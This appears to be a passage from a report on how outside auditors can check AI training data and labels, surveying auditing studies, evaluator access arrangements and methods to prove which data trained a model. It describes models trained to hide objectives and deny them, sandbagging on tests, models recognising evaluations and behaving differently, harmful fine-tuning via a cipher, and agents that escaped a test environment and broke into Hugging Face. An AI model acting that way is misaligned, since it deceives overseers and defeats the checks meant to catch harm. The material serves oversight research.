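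*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, while a team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded. With so few teams, this could be luck. If access made no difference and one team had to fail, there was a 25% chance that it would be that one. The comparison also can't separate the value of the data from that of the parameters.

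A later Anthropic project used AI agents as auditors, which let researchers repeat the exercise many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents' success depended on tools for examining the model's internals and a tool for searching the training data by meaning. The researchers had developed the agents partly on this same model, so success rates may be lower on other models.

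This case also probably makes training data look more useful than it usually is. Marks and colleagues had trained the model partly on documents that described the behavior they wanted, so a good search could find something close to the answer. But an auditor who searched the number lists from the subliminal learning experiments would find only numbers. The case also involved only one model, with a fault that researchers had planted on purpose, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults which emerge more diffusely during training may be harder to find.

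### What the data adds

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured the value of access to training data more directly. The researchers trained GPT models on eight harmful datasets and five harmless ones. The harmful datasets could all get past ordinary content filters, and they included one with the insecure code, one that taught the model a cipher, and one that was 99% harmless. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, investigated each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how often the auditor detected the harmful models when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless ones.

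| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model from before and after training | 1.4% |
| A standard test with 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Questions, training data and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Questions, training data and a version of the test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

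The data was most useful for deciding what to ask the model. In one audit, the auditor read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the trained model answered. Nobody would have thought to ask in that cipher without seeing the data.

When the auditor has the full set of tools, a harmless model passes 99% of the time and a harmful one 43.8% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.99 / 0.438, or about 2.3. Someone who gave a model a 70% chance of being harmless would raise that to 84% after it passed. They would raise it only to 75% if the auditor had just the training data, and would stay at about 70% if the auditor could only ask questions.

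The percentages are less precise than they look. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. One combination of tools detected 4.2% of the harmful models at that rate but 59.5% at a 5% rate. The harmful datasets were deliberate attacks, and a labeling company's honest mistakes may leave different traces.

### Auditors without the data

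Each of the 56 models in Sheshadri and colleagues' collection has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified the behavior 35.5% of the time, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. The scoring was lenient, because the auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

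The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. It did best on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and worse on models that had learned it from example conversations. It did worst when the researchers had also trained those models, using good and bad examples, not to disclose the behavior. Its average success rate across tools fell from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. Labels usually take the form of example answers or judgments of good and bad, so behavior that comes from labels may be among the hardest to discover by questioning a model.

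In one case, the auditor learned about the training data through the model. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this by chatting with it. When the auditor used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. An auditor with the training file could have read the training conversations directly.

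Access to a model's parameters did not make up for missing training data in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One group trained some models to sandbag, meaning to perform worse on a test than they could, and gave others harmless quirks as a distraction. The auditors could examine the models' internals but did not know how the other group had trained them. After 160 hours of work, they had classified one of five models correctly, fewer than they could expect from flipping a coin. When they could also train the models, they got two right.

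One method, training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, did restore the hidden performance every time. But it also improved some of the honest models, so the auditors had trouble telling which models had been sandbagging. Some of the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so a record of where their training answers came from would probably have exposed them.

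Audits can work well when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company without concealing it and two harmless models. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either harmless model.

Auditors can also learn about the data indirectly. Kocher and colleagues compare a model's predictions on ordinary web text before and after a stage of training, and list the words that the later version favors more. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the list includes "cake" and "baking". On models with hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method needs a copy of the model from before it was trained on the labels, which a certifier could require the developer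 to keep. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out hidden behavior without knowing what triggers it, by training a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples.

### Models that recognize tests

Besides needing many conversations, tests of the finished model may not show how it normally behaves. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can tell when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the main reasons testing a model just before release is not enough. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs of scheming, also found in its work with OpenAI that awareness of being tested affects how models behave.

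If a model recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in them, a tester needs 20 times as many conversations to find a harm. Finding a harm that occurs in one of every 1,000 real conversations would take about 60,000 test conversations instead of 3,000. If the model recognizes every test, the tester can't find the harm with any number of conversations.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference in 2014 by driving two Volkswagens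 with measuring equipment on board.

The road tests worked because the cars were in normal use. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to monitor real conversations, but this may reveal a problem only after it has harmed users. Regulators could also have found Volkswagen's test-detecting software by reading the code. A language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and then there would be no such code to find.

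An auditor with the training data could still search it for questions that closely resemble the tests. Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas much like its tests improved the scores without reducing misbehavior in separate audits, which suggests that the search would be worthwhile. A model can't change its labels when an auditor reads them. A developer could still hand over the wrong file, much as PIP showed its auditors records of the approved gel.

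### What outside assessors can see

Companies publish very little about how they label their data. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed published documents on six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the documents describe what kind of preference data the developers collected but give few details about how the developers chose and trained labelers or how labelers' backgrounds might affect the results. Recent documents disclose less than older ones.

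Until recently, outside evaluators mostly saw models too. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the model, a version without its usual restrictions, its raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. These materials did not include training data. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report.

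In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised employee-like access for outside evaluators, who would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR. It says that the company can't publish some information, such as training information, and will instead give evaluators deep access to the company's information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe what those two organizations will do. The table also includes an earlier investigation at OpenAI, which Goyal and colleagues describe. It took place after OpenAI's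 agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

| Assessor | Company | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models undermine attempts to align or control them, and whether training encourages this |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
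| Three outside researchers | OpenAI | Six days | Seven questions about the Hugging Face break-in, agreed in advance |

Apollo Research's assignment comes closest to examining labels. The team will have to look at what training rewards to find out whether it encourages a model to undermine its developers. Its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on. Transluce will examine tests, which provide evidence about outcomes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly whether assessors may read preference data, labeling rules or labelers' work logs.

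Even if auditors are allowed to inspect the training data, the public might not learn what they find. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A developer could withhold its labeling rules for the same reason. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed something, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

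NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but considers the four organizations credible. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the Anthropic arrangement because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The criticism is harsh on METR, which disclosed those ties itself, but the point about authority is hard to answer. By contrast, plants in Gujarat's reformed system could neither choose nor dismiss their auditors.

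### Proposals and a legal duty

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a fuller system. Auditors would have access to a company's model internals, training processes, decision records and staff to verify its safety claims. Labeling would fall under training processes. Each audit would state one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and at the highest, they can rule out serious deception.

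The proposal recommends that all developers of leading models start at the lowest level, which is the best of current practice, and that the most advanced ones soon move to the next. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible, so an audit of labeling that relied on the developer's own files would leave room for a substitution like PIP's. Under the proposal, an official body would supervise the auditors, and their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them change. For example, a labeling certificate might lapse when the developer changes its AI judge.

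Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors can make up for limited access in other ways. They trained small neural networks to perform three audit tasks, varying each network's size, its access to the audited model and the number of queries it could make. More queries and a larger network helped more than better access in measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. But access was decisive for catching a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. Some access to the model's internals was crucial for detecting lies by language models, but deeper access added little.

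They did not vary access to training data, though they suggest that others could extend the method to documents and logs. Such a study might help a certifier negotiate with a developer that refuses to hand over its preference data but will allow more tests.

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier model developers. The state's SB 315 requires one every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If auditors compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, they may have no reason to look at training data labels unless the framework mentions them.

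### Proving which data trained a model

An auditor who receives a training file still needs to know that the model learned from it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for a developer to prove this to a verifier:

1. Before training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of every example and combines them with a random number to produce a code called a seed. The seed fixes the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example would change the whole order.
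2. The developer trains the model and saves copies of it at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the saved copies.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that it produces the reported starting values and order.
5. The verifier tests whether each copy has a fresh memory of the examples that supposedly came just before it.
6. The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of copies and checks that the result is close to the developer's. Small differences between computers rule out an exact match.

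Fixing the order of the training examples makes it hard for a developer to arrange harmless data so that it appears to have produced a model that really learned from something else.

The memory test uses the loss, which is lower when the model finds an example more predictable:

memorization = average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on this example

In a hypothetical case, the average loss on unseen examples is 3.2. If the loss on one example falls from 3.2 to 2.9 over a stretch of training, its memorization has risen from 0 to 0.3, which suggests that the example was in that stretch. Choi and colleagues found that memorization usually peaks right after the model trains on an example and then fades, so the test can also reveal examples that are in the wrong place.

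They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, over 18 stretches of 1,000 training steps each. The low-compute tests needed only 1% of the data and added about 1.3% to the computation used for training. These tests could detect when a developer had joined two different training runs together or left some of the reported data out of training.

Undisclosed extra data is harder to catch, because a verifier can't test for examples it has never seen. Repeating part of the training reveals the extra data only if the verifier picks a part that used it. If a developer adds secret data to half of the 18 stretches, repeating three at random will catch it about 90% of the time. If the secret data is in only one stretch, the chance is 17%, unless the verifier can identify that stretch from an unusually large change in the model's parameters. Repeating three stretches takes a sixth as much computation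 as the original training.

If the method works for that kind of training, it should therefore catch a developer who adds hundreds of thousands of uncertified pairs to 20,000 certified ones. It would probably miss something as small as the 90 answers based on Hitler's life. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect small additions, including ones that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger.

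It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces new answers as it trains, so nobody can fingerprint them beforehand. The preference pairs used to train a reward model or for direct preference optimization are fixed in advance, so a developer might be able to prove that it trained on them. However, Choi and colleagues tested only ordinary training on text, and memorization seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the model less. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) points out that methods based on memorization work poorly for reinforcement learning, because the data reaches the model only through the reward model's preferences. It proposes looking for traces of the data in the model's behavior instead.

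Developers may also object to giving a verifier their data, code and parameters. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Other researchers have worked on cryptographic proofs that show a model was trained on certain data but don't reveal the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes one such system, but it takes minutes to prove a single training step for a network with ten million parameters, and large language models have thousands of times as many. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method for handling the differences between computers, which records how numbers were rounded so that a verifier with another type of chip can repeat the training exactly.

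A proof of training data could confirm that the file contained the ibuprofen pair, with B labeled as the better answer. But the proof would be just as valid if a crowd worker had clicked on B after three seconds, or if the friendlier answer was labeled as better in every pair in the file.

The saved copies could also help an auditor find out what the model learned from the labels. The auditor could start from the last copy before the preference stage, remove the suspicious pairs, repeat the stage and compare the new model's answers about medicines with the original's. Preference training usually takes far less computing power than pre-training, so a developer could do this for a few groups of labels, though not for every pair.
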